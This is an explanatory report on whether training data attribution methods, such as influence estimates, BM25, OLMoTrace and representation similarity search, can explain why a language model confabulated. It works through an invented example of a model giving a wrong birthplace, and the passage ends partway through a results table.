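# Can training data attribution diagnose why a language model confabulated?

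## Confabulation, attribution and the claim being tested

Training data attribution methods try to connect a model's output with the examples the model learned from, by scoring or ranking those examples by how much each contributed to the output. Proponents name diagnosis as one use. Large language models sometimes present falsehoods as fact, and a ranked list of training documents seems a natural place to look for the reason. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of the field by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), lists "hallucination reduction" among the benefits and describes the aim as "causal attribution of generated outputs to specific training samples". *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also concerns diagnosis, specifically tracing undesirable behaviour in language models.

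As an invented example, suppose a user asks a language model where the chemist Mira Halden was born. She was born in Graz, but the model answers Vienna. Anyone who wants to fix the error or complain about it will want to know where that answer came from. The person investigating doesn't know whether the training data include a page that gives Vienna as her birthplace, several pages that disagree, or nothing about her birth.

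### How a language model produces a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. In pre-training, developers run a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning then uses fewer examples, and often human ratings, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

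Training does not record which document changed which parameter. A page on Halden, if there was one, survives as a tiny adjustment to parameters that also encode Portuguese grammar and the boiling point of ethanol. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives some idea of how scattered the result is. The study used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which two mid-sized models complete correctly. For each prompt, it looked for a set of layers (successive processing stages) that was enough to produce the right answer, here "German", but no longer enough if any layer was removed. The layers left out of the set received internal values from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. Most facts needed more than one layer. The necessary layers were often not adjacent, one layer could serve several facts,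 and for most facts at least one other set of layers also worked. So the model has no separate entry for Halden that a developer could open to find its source.

The answer itself comes from a random draw. Software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

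P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives Vienna 40%, Graz 30%, Linz 20% and Salzburg 10%, with each city a single token. At temperature 1, the software samples with those probabilities. At 0.5, they become roughly 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, Vienna.

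### What counts as a confabulation

Psychiatrists use "confabulation" for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. For language models, "hallucination" is the more common term, and "confabulation" has no settled meaning.

In the broad sense, a confabulation is a false statement that a model presents as fact. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, uses roughly this sense but also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues use the word to mean errors of factual recall. They measured these errors in 38 models, and ran the models that had no special reasoning mode at temperature 0, so that those models' answers involved no random sampling.

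*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) defines confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer "is sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed" (the number that starts the random draw). For example, when asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly with G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned from erroneous data, such as common misconceptions. It also excludes falsehoods generated in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors and confabulations look alike from outside but have different mechanisms, and Farquhar and colleagues think that a single label for them is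 unhelpful.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, draw the line almost the other way round, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They put a question in many equivalent wordings and under several sampling settings. If any attempt brings the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, it is a confabulation. The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation under one definition and a semantic illusion under the other. The Halden error could fall in any of four places:

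| Answers to the Halden question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna on every attempt and in every wording | Consistent error, outside the definition | Confabulation |
| Vienna on every attempt, but Graz in some other wording | Resampling the original question would not flag it | Semantic illusion |
| Vienna, Linz or Salzburg, never Graz | Confabulation | Confabulation |
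| Sometimes Vienna, sometimes Graz | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

All four are confabulations in the broad sense, which is how this report uses the word from here on. Someone investigating why a model gave the wrong birthplace cannot start by assuming either that the error is arbitrary or that it is not.

### Asking again

Asking the same question again is an obvious and easy first test for confabulation under the narrow definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A search for the document behind "3 July" would mostly have been an attempt to explain a random choice.

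The same goes for Halden. If ten attempts produce a mixture of Austrian cities, chance played a large part in the user getting Vienna. An explanation then has to cover why the model spread its probability over those cities and why it gave an answer at all. If all ten attempts produce Vienna, something in the parameters favours Vienna, and it makes sense to ask how it got there.

Farquhar and colleagues turned this test into a number. They sample ten answers at temperature 1 and group the ones that share a meaning, where two answers belong together if each implies the other in the judgement of a second language model. Then they compute the entropy of the groups,

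SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*. In the simplest version that share is just the fraction of the ten answers. Four Viennas, three Grazes, two Linzes and a Salzburg give 1.28. Ten Viennas give 0, however differently the sentences run. Over 30 combinations of model and question set, a randomly chosen correct answer had about a 79% chance of scoring as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. That is good evidence that arbitrary errors were common in the models they tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

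A measure of this kind can't detect errors that recur. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that had the same meaning in all fifteen resamples, and semantic entropy performed at about chance or below on them. They also counted both types of error in models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while recurring errors held steady or rose slightly. If this trend has continued, a confabulation from a current model is more likely to be a recurring error than one from a 2024 model.

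A recurring error is not by itself evidence of a bad document. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest it could be misconceptions widespread in the training data or biases that enter during supervised training. The first explanation fits poorly with one of their own results. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Developers draw on much of the same public web, so a misconception common there should lead both models into the same error more often than that. However, Llama is also five times the size and may have learned the right answer where Qwen did not.

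The test is easy to run badly. At temperature 0, the model that puts 40% on Vienna and 30% on Graz answers Vienna every time, so it looks stable. Ten sampled Viennas in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model that puts 80% on Vienna would produce such a run about one time in nine.

Rewording a question can help show whether a model that answered it wrongly has learned the right fact. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and found that 62% of wrong answers became correct under some rewording, instruction or sampling setting, as long as the instructions did not invite the model to admit doubt. About ten paraphrases were enough for a stable classification. If rewording a question as "In which city was Halden born?" produces the correct answer, Graz, the model may well have learned the fact, and the remaining question is why the original wording failed to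 elicit it. Graz could also plausibly be a lucky guess, since Austria has so few large cities.

### Three families of method

Suppose that Vienna survives all this. An investigator who goes looking for its origin has three families of method to choose from.

*Retrieval of similar text* searches the training data for passages that resemble the answer. A common tool is the search formula BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Another tool, OLMoTrace, looks for word-for-word matches.

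*Influence estimates* predict how the output would change if developers removed a training example or changed its weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as a whole in this way. The best-known estimate, the influence function, approximates the change from the trained model without retraining.

*Concept attribution* starts inside the model and divides responsibility for an output among human-readable concepts, perhaps "Austrian city" and "chemist" in Halden's case. Developers built one model, Steerling-8B, for this purpose. The approach can also help with the search for documents. *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to improve training data attribution.

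### The argument in four premises

For any of these methods to explain the Halden error, four things have to hold.

1. The false answer depends on identifiable training examples. Particular documents led the model to Vienna, in some sense of "led" that needs a definition of cause.
2. A method can score examples by that dependence. Pang and colleagues put this formally, as a search for the subset of the training data to which the probability of the output is most sensitive.
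3. The top-scored examples are the ones on which the error depends. If a page about Viennese chemists heads the list, then that page, and not some other page far down the ranking, is what the answer rests on.
4. Changing those examples would correct the error. A developer who deletes the page, or changes Vienna to Graz in it, and trains the model again will get Graz.

If these premises are true, attribution can show why the model answered Vienna and what to do about it. Each premise is a separate empirical claim, so a person could accept any of them and still doubt the next.

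Developers have the most direct use for the conclusion. A developer who knew which documents were responsible would correct or delete them, retrain or fine-tune the model, and perhaps search the rest of the data for mistakes from the same source. If the list of documents were wrong, the developer would waste a training run and the model would still answer "Vienna".

An auditor would use the same list to check the developer's account of the error, including whether the false birthplace came from a source that the developer should have filtered out or from one that anybody would have trusted. This check is hard to do because outsiders seldom see what a model was trained on. NIST lists the lack of visibility into training data among the reasons that the risks of these systems are hard to estimate.

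People harmed by a false statement could also use attribution results. A wrong birthplace does little harm, but in NIST's example a confabulated summary of patient records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. An injured person could take an attribution result to the publisher of the offending page and demand a correction, or cite it against the developer who trained on that page. The developer could cite the same result to shift the blame to the publisher. The outcome of such a dispute would depend heavily on who chooses the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to support it.

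## What it means for training data to cause a false answer

The claim that the Halden error depends on particular training examples needs a definition of "depends". Attribution researchers usually use a counterfactual definition, in which an answer depends on a document if a model trained without that document would have answered differently or with less confidence.

### The counterfactual effect

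Suppose a developer trains one model on the full data *D* and a second model, in the same way, on the data without a set of examples *S*. The counterfactual effect of *S* on the answer "Vienna" is the difference between the two models' probabilities,

E(S) = P(Vienna | x, trained on D) − P(Vienna | x, trained on D without S),

where *x* is the question about Halden's birthplace. A positive effect means that the examples pushed the model towards Vienna. A page that gives Graz would probably have a negative effect. If *S* holds one example, E(S) is that example's leave-one-out effect, and if it holds several, E(S) is their group effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, draw the same distinction, though they subtract in the opposite order and allow any measurement of the model in place of the probability. Many studies measure the loss, −ln P. For one trained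 model and one answer, loss and probability put the candidates in the same order.

Deletion is only one way to change the data. A developer could also correct "Vienna" to "Graz" on a page, or swap the page for an unrelated one, and each change leads to a different second model. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such experiments, with changes ranging from a few tokens to a whole document. So "this page caused the error" is incomplete unless the speaker says what would have been there instead.

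### Resemblance, support and blame

A page supports the false answer if a reader who trusted the page would conclude that the chemist was born in Vienna. A page can also resemble the answer without supporting it. For example, a concert review that mentions Vienna and a singer called Mira Halden shares most of the answer's key words but has nothing to do with the chemist. Neither resemblance nor support is enough to establish whether the model would have answered differently without the page.

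In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use true facts to give an idea of how much the sentences that support an answer can differ from those that cause it. They trained a small language model on English Wikipedia and found which facts it had learned. Then they trained a second model without the sentences that mention both halves of such a fact, for example Warsaw and Poland, and without some that mention only one half. On the 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences by this rough measure, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The second model lost 261 of the facts that the first had learned, about two in five, but the net drop was smaller because it gained others that the first had got wrong. It still learned most of the first model's facts without the sentences that seemed to be their source.

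Some of the gains suggest that contributing to a false answer is not enough to deserve blame. Without the Warsaw sentences, a model that had got the Czech capital wrong could answer Prague. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because Warsaw no longer competed for the answer. If they are right, true sentences about Poland had helped to cause a false answer about another country, though nobody who wrote them did anything wrong. To blame someone, an investigator must show both that the data had an effect and that the person broke a standard, such as a publisher's duty to check a birthplace. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence estimates can lead to unwarranted blame by picking out the wrong data, but the Warsaw case suggests that blame could be unwarranted even when the estimates pick out the right data.

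### Redundant causes

Suppose three pages say that Halden was born in Vienna, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.80. Removing any single page and retraining lowers the probability to 0.79, so each page has a leave-one-out effect of 0.01. Removing all three and retraining lowers it to 0.15, so the group effect is 0.65. This is more than twenty times the sum of the three individual effects, which is 0.03.

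Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination. Their standard example is a prisoner whom two marksmen shoot at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. The prisoner would have died from either shot alone, so a test that removes one cause at a time identifies neither shot as a cause. The same test identifies none of the three publishers' pages as a cause, because the model would still have answered Vienna if any one of them had been removed.

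The test can also point to the wrong page. Suppose the data include a history of chemistry in Vienna that mentions Halden as a visiting lecturer, and that removing this page alone lowers the probability to 0.77. That drop of 0.03 is the largest leave-one-out effect of any page, but a developer who deletes the page and retrains the model will still get Vienna.

How large the gap can be is a matter of exact calculation in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Hu and colleagues proved that for *c* identical copies of a training example,

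effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

Here *h* is the leverage of one copy, meaning how far the model's prediction for that example moves when the example's label moves by one unit. The ratio is always greater than *c*. For three copies with a leverage of 0.01 it is 3.06, so adding up the single effects gives nearly the right total. With a leverage of 0.3 it is 21, and it grows without limit as *ch* approaches 1. Since *ch* is the leverage of all the copies together, single effects understate the total most when the copies are almost the only data that bear on the point, as three pages about an obscure chemist would be. The formula does not apply to language models, but the same problem plausibly arises in them when little training data covers a fact.

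The effects of deleting training examples can also cancel each other. Hu and colleagues constructed cases in which deleting either of two examples alone moves a prediction in the same direction, but deleting both changes it less than deleting one of them.

A partial remedy is to delete the top-ranked example, refit the model, rank the remaining examples again and repeat. This did better than a single ranking in all of Hu and colleagues' tests, which used data on concrete strength, waveforms and handwritten digits. But the procedure can't undo a bad first choice, and it provably fails on some clusters of duplicates. In the Halden case it would delete the history of chemistry first, so a developer limited to three deletions would leave at least one of the Vienna pages in the data.

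In *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues studied how duplicates affect the choice of which training examples to keep. They used a model that copies the label of the nearest training example. If every example has a duplicate, removing one leaves a copy in place, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The same difficulty arises when tracing a false answer to its training data.

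They also examined the Shapley score, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. It credits each example with the change it makes when added to the data, averaged over all possible orders of adding the examples. Interchangeable duplicates get equal shares. If the rest of the data stay fixed, each Vienna page gets 0.65 / 3, or about 0.22, and all three rise to the top. With 300 copies, each would get about 0.002 and they would all rank low. Patel and colleagues proved that choosing examples by either score can be far worse than the best choice, even when the scores are exact. They recommend removing duplicates before scoring at a suitable level, which for Halden would mean treating the three pages as one item. The hard part would be recognising that a page with "born in Vienna" belongs with one that has "a native of the Austrian capital".

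Experiments show that ignoring these interactions can lead to poor results. In one test in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), a standard influence estimate scored images of digits one by one, and the highest scorers became the training set for a new classifier. That classifier did worse than one trained on a random selection because the chosen images left out whole classes. The best method for single removals also may not be the best for joint ones. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares ten families of predictive model on training data split into 24 groups, and finds that one family had the smallest error for joint removals and another for single ones. Good results on single examples are therefore weak evidence that a method would find the three Vienna pages.

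### Contributing and sole causes

With all three pages removed, Vienna still has a probability of 0.15. Vienna is Austria's largest city, so a model might well give it that probability for anyone described only as an Austrian chemist. The pages are therefore a contributing cause of the answer. Under Nadkarni and colleagues' definition, too, a change to the data has a causal effect if the behaviour changes measurably, even if other causes exist and the behaviour doesn't disappear.

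When causes overlap, their separate effects don't add up to the whole, so dividing the 0.65 drop by 0.80 doesn't show that the pages were 81% responsible. Suppose a developer could remove the general association between Austrian chemists and Vienna while keeping the pages, and the probability fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. By the same arithmetic, the association would be 2.5% responsible, leaving 16.5% not attributed to either.

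The two contributions also differ in how many documents they involve. *LMD3* (2024), a study of how a model's behaviour depends on the amount of similar text in its training data, describes a "data attribution hypothesis" that specific behaviours come from specific sets of examples. It points out that this hypothesis implicitly assumes each set is small compared with the whole corpus. Three pages fit that assumption, but an association learned from every Austrian biography on the web may not, and no ranked list of ten documents could represent it.

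### "Why Vienna?" is two questions

Someone who asks why the model said Vienna may want to know why it said Vienna rather than Graz, or why it named a city rather than saying "I don't know". These contrastive questions can have different answers. Pages about Halden mainly affect the choice between cities. Fine-tuning may have more influence on whether a model with little relevant information names a city at all. If raters preferred confident answers to admissions of ignorance, the responsible examples could be conversations about car repair or tax returns. A search of the pre-training data would miss them because they are in a different dataset.

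The effect of removing the three pages on the probability of Vienna does not distinguish between the two questions, or even show whether the error would go away. In the invented figures below, this effect is 0.65 in two different situations.

| Training data | Vienna | Graz | Another city | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the three pages | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Without them, where other pages give Graz | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
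| Without them, where no page gives a birthplace | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Without them or any birthplace, and with fine-tuning that rewards admitting ignorance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Deletion corrects the answer if other pages give Graz as the birthplace. If no page gives a birthplace, deletion usually replaces one false city with another, and stopping the model from guessing requires changing the fine-tuning data.

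An investigator can measure a contrast directly by comparing the probabilities of two answers. The odds of Vienna against Graz start at 10 to 1. Without the three pages, they become 1 to 5 if other pages give Graz and 1 to 1 if none does. Sindlinger and colleagues apply the idea to individual documents by estimating a document's influence on the correct sentence and subtracting its influence on an incorrect one. Any influence that raises both equally, such as that of general text about Austrian births, cancels out. This method requires knowing the correct answer, which someone investigating a known error usually does. A contrast with "I don't know" is harder to measure because that answer has many possible wordings, and the investigator would have to add up their probabilities.

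### Missing pages

Now suppose that no page says Halden was born in Vienna or in Graz, and the model guesses Vienna. If the developer had included her obituary, which gives Graz, the model would have answered correctly, so the obituary's absence is a counterfactual cause of the error. Its effect is the change that would follow from adding the obituary to the training data. A method that scores the examples in the data can't score a missing one, but it will still return a full list of those it can score. The investigator might receive ten pages about Viennese chemists, each with an effect close to zero.

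A well-known difficulty with causation by omission is that the counterfactual test counts too many omissions as causes. If a plant dies because the gardener didn't water it, the king's failure to water it also counts as a cause, since the plant would have lived if he had. People name the gardener because watering the plant was the gardener's job. Many missing pages would likewise count as causes of the Halden error, such as an obituary, a university biography, or a translation of either. A missing page is worth naming as a cause when there was some reason to expect it in the data. Perhaps the developer's quality filter discarded the obituary, or the newspaper that published it blocked the developer's web crawler. The developer's record of what it collected and discarded could show this. Adding the obituary to the data and retraining would test whether its absence caused the error.

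### Retraining is a random draw

What a model learns depends on chance as well as data, because training starts from random parameters and usually takes the data in a random order. All of these effects compare two models as if only the data mattered. A developer who trains on the same data with a different random seed gets a different model, which might give Vienna a probability of 0.80 or 0.60, or might prefer Graz. If one run with a page gives Vienna and one run without it gives Graz, either the page or the seed may have made the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each of their two models only once, with the sentences in unrelated orders, so some of the 261 lost facts may be due to chance.

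In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the effect of removing one training image stood out from the noise of training in small image classifiers. They trained on 150 images of handwritten digits or 500 small colour photographs, removed one image at a time and retrained from ten different starting points, keeping five late versions of the model from each run. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The mean p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. With a fixed starting point and only the order of the data varying, the means fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise. Effects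 were harder to detect in a larger model of a more modern type, which had a mean of 0.786 on the digits, again with only the order varying.

Nguyen and colleagues found pairs of training and test images with stable effects in most of their experiments, though such pairs were rare. They advise trusting attribution only in these cases. A false birthplace that appears on only one page might be such a case, but an investigator could not know that without training several models.

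A common response to the noise is to average the leave-one-out effect over many runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites several studies that found even these averages unreliable. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take a more hopeful view, that leave-one-out effects are noisy rather than meaningless. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that the data determine. An effect is then a difference between two distributions, and its simplest form is a difference between averages:

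Mean effect of S = average P(Vienna | x) over models trained on D − average P(Vienna | x) over models trained on D without S.

This definition makes the effect of a single page well defined, but measuring it can take hundreds of training runs. Suppose the probability of Vienna varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an effect of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero, a developer would need about 200 runs with the page and 200 without it. The group effect of 0.65 would be obvious from one run with the group and one without it. Redundancy therefore makes single-page tests harder, because it shrinks the effect without reducing the noise.

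In *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effects of just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a small language model, took 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 seeds, one model was trained on all the data and 50 others each omitted a different example. The full training set had only 1,024 short stretches of text. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, which should cancel some of the noise. No developer could do this for a large model's pre-training.

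An average can also miss an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models vary far more. Something similar could happen with Halden. Suppose every model trained with a certain page gives Vienna a probability of 0.55, while without it half the models give 0.95 and half give 0.15. The average is 0.55 either way, so the mean effect is zero, yet in half the runs the page determines whether the model answers Vienna or something else. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compare the variance of the two distributions and the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far the values in one would have to move to match the other. In the Halden example, that distance is 0.40. They tested these measures on small regression problems and handwritten digits,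 not on language models.

A developer who is about to retrain needs a statement about the distribution of models, because the next model will be a new draw from it. But the user's complaint concerns one particular model. Nguyen and colleagues note that an investigator can hold that model fixed and compare it with the range of models that training without the page might have produced. If only three in ten models trained on the full data would have answered Vienna, then this model's answer is partly due to its seed, and that part can't be attributed to any document.

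## Similar text in the training data and what it shows

A developer is unlikely to retrain a large model to explain one wrong birthplace, but can search the training data within seconds for text that resembles the answer. The search measures only resemblance, not whether the text supports the answer or influenced the model to give it. How much a match shows depends on how the search works.

### Matching words

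BM25 ignores the order of the words on a page and counts only which words from the query appear there and how often. One common version of the formula is

score = Σ ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A)).

The sum runs over the words of the query. *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* the number that contain the word, so the first factor is large for rare words. In the second factor, *f* is how often the word appears on the page, *L* is the page's length, and *A* is the average page length. The settings *k* and *b* are often about 1.5 and 0.75. On a page of average length, the second factor is then 1 for a word that appears once and only 2.2 for a word that appears ten times, so further repetitions soon add little.

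Suppose an investigator searches a million pages for "chemist Mira Halden born Vienna". "Halden" is on 40 pages, "Mira" on 2,000, "Vienna" on 5,000, "chemist" on 20,000 and "born" on 100,000, which gives them weights of 10.1, 6.2, 5.3, 3.9 and 2.3. Four pages of average length, each with one use of every matching word, would score as follows:

| Text on the page | Query words missing | Score | Supports "Vienna"? |
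|---|---|---|---|
| The chemist Mira Halden was not born in Vienna | None | 27.8 | No |
| The chemist Mira Halden was born in Graz | Vienna | 22.5 | No |
| The singer Mira Halden performed in Vienna | chemist, born | 21.6 | No |
| The chemist Mira Halden, a native of the Austrian capital | born, Vienna | 20.2 | Yes |

The only page that supports the error ranks last. A high score shows that a page contains the query's rarer words and, if the collection is the model's training data, that the model trained on that page. The investigator still has to read the page's claims about Halden, and even then won't know how the page affected the model.

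### Matching exact phrases

OLMoTrace looks for runs of words that appear in both a model's answer and its training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) can offer this tool because it publishes the training data for its OLMo models. One model's data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning examples. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches all of this in a few seconds.

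The search uses an index of suffixes, which lists every position in the training data, sorted in dictionary order by the text from that position to the end. To look up "Halden was born in Vienna", the software finds where that phrase would fall in the list. If the data don't contain the phrase, one of the two entries on either side of that spot shares the longest opening with it, perhaps "Halden was born in Graz". A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point.

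OLMoTrace does this from every position in the answer in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It keeps about one match for every twenty tokens of the answer, favouring long runs of uncommon words. For each match it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.5 seconds on average.

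A hit proves that this exact string was in the training data, which is more definite than anything a BM25 score shows, but it doesn't show what the document says about the string. "Mira Halden was born in Vienna" would match a page that quotes the sentence and calls it a myth. If only "was born in Vienna" matches, the investigator sees ten documents drawn at random from what may be thousands of biographies. The page about a native of the Austrian capital would not match either phrase. When GPT-4o rated the retrieved documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many of the documents were only loosely related to the conversation.

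Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that it is true. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, told the news site GeekWire in 2025, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." In the same article, Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, went further and said that some documents contained errors and "ended up misleading the model", but an exact text match can't establish that they misled it.

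The article also gives an arithmetic example. Anthropic had found that its Claude model used complex internal processes to add 36 and 59. Ai2 then found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in its own training data. A model trained on those documents may have memorised the answer, or it may have learned to add and would have reached 95 without them. Asking the model for sums that never appear in the data would be a better test of which it did.

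### Matching representations

A third kind of search compares meanings instead of words. A language model turns a passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Passages about similar things tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. This search could well find the page about the native of the Austrian capital.

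Steerling-8B, the model built for concept attribution, comes with such a search. The technical paper, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, defines the result for an output *x* as

TopK over D of sim(r(x), r(D)),

where *D* is a chunk of training text, *r* is the model's own encoder (the part that turns text into a vector) and sim is the similarity of the two vectors. In words, the search returns the *k* training chunks that the model represents most like its output. Guide Labs argues that the scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's actual representation and not an outside standard. It says this is guaranteed when the search uses the same encoder that feeds the model's predictions.

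The working system doesn't meet that condition. Guide Labs describes an index of about 11 billion chunks, roughly 150 tokens each for web text, with vectors that come from a different model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. To search the index, Steerling-8B processes a chunk of its own answer and averages the internal values into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network converts this into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the size the index uses, and the software looks for the chunks with the nearest vectors.

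Guide Labs trained the converting network to reproduce the vector that the Qwen model would give the same text. If the network did this perfectly, the results would depend only on the wording of the answer, so another model or a person who wrote "Mira Halden was born in Vienna" would get the same list of chunks. Anything specific to how Steerling-8B represents Halden would affect the list only through the network's errors.

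The index also stores its vectors in compressed form, at 64 bytes each instead of 4,096. To check how much this hurts retrieval, Guide Labs took 1,000 chunks from the index and searched for each of them. The right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that compression loses little, but it doesn't show whether a retrieved chunk contributed to an answer. A hit shows only that the Qwen model gives the two texts similar vectors, and it is hard to judge from the scores how similar the texts are. In the paper's example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the three passages shown, all about investing, each score 0.96.

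### "Shaped" or "similar"

Guide Labs has described this search in very different ways. In its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), it wrote that it could trace output to the training data that "drove the output". In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), published in March, it wrote that it could trace a generation to "specific training documents that shaped it" and model behaviour to "specific training influences". But in the later technical paper, under the heading "Similarity not causation", Guide Labs states that it does not claim training influence, because that would mean approximating the effect of retraining on different data.

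The disclaimer is accurate, but Guide Labs still uses stronger language in places. Elsewhere in the same paper, it introduces the feature as a way to find the "most influential" training examples, before calling it a scalable proxy for influence and not a causal account. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), a post about the company's chat product, has a heading about tracing output to its "training data source", but the text below it offers only the "most similar" chunks.

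The March post's examples show why the wording matters. To illustrate factual knowledge, Guide Labs pairs the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" with passages about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th. These passages share a topic and a sentence pattern with the claim about Obama, but they don't contain the fact. Guide Labs also pairs the start of a proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational with a passage on disproof by counterexample, which is a different method. Neither example shows a document that supports the output, let alone one that shaped it.

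Guide Labs also suggests that tracing a factual claim to a poor or outdated source is the first step towards correcting it. A developer who followed that advice for the error about Halden might delete whichever page ranked first. If that page was about another Austrian chemist, deleting it would probably not help correct the error.

### Why developers use similarity anyway

Ai2 and Guide Labs search for similar text mainly because the search takes little enough computation to run on every answer. Liu and colleagues at Ai2 consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens, and Guide Labs says much the same of its own model. Both teams also think that similar text is more likely than other text to have influenced the output. Ai2 assumes this of text that shares wording with the output. Guide Labs argues that its search suits Steerling-8B because training aligned the model's representations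 with human-readable concepts, so passages that share concepts with an output should have similar representations.

The results are also easy to inspect. A user of OLMoTrace who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a matching document, follow the link to the original web page and judge whether to believe it. This helps the user check the claim whether or not the page influenced the model's answer. Guide Labs mentions copyright, where similarity is more direct evidence of the source. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is hard to explain without a copy in the training data. This reasoning doesn't apply to a one-word birthplace, because a model could name Vienna without having read anything about Halden.

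At best, similarity search reduces billions of documents to a few that someone can read and perhaps test as causes of a confabulation. This helps only if the cause is among them. If the model learned to guess from fine-tuning conversations about tax returns, the search is unlikely to list them for a confabulation about another subject.

### Pages that keep the topic but lose the answer

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested how often a search finds text that supports an answer rather than text that is only on the same subject. It used FakeWiki, 3,537 encyclopaedia articles that language models wrote about people, places and things that don't exist. Each article came with five questions whose answers had at most five words.

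The collection also includes three kinds of variant: paraphrases, articles on unrelated subjects with the same answers hidden in them (for instance in a footnote), and "anti-documents". Anti-documents keep the topic, the name and most of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. For example, an anti-document for a biography of Halden would still cover her career in chemistry but would omit or change the fact that she was born in Graz.

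Li and colleagues trained nine small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on this text and asked them the questions plainly and in four kinds of disguise. Each attribution method then ranked the documents for each response. A ranking counted as a success if any version with the right facts appeared in the top ten. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the nine models.

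| Form of the question | Best ordinary retrieval method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
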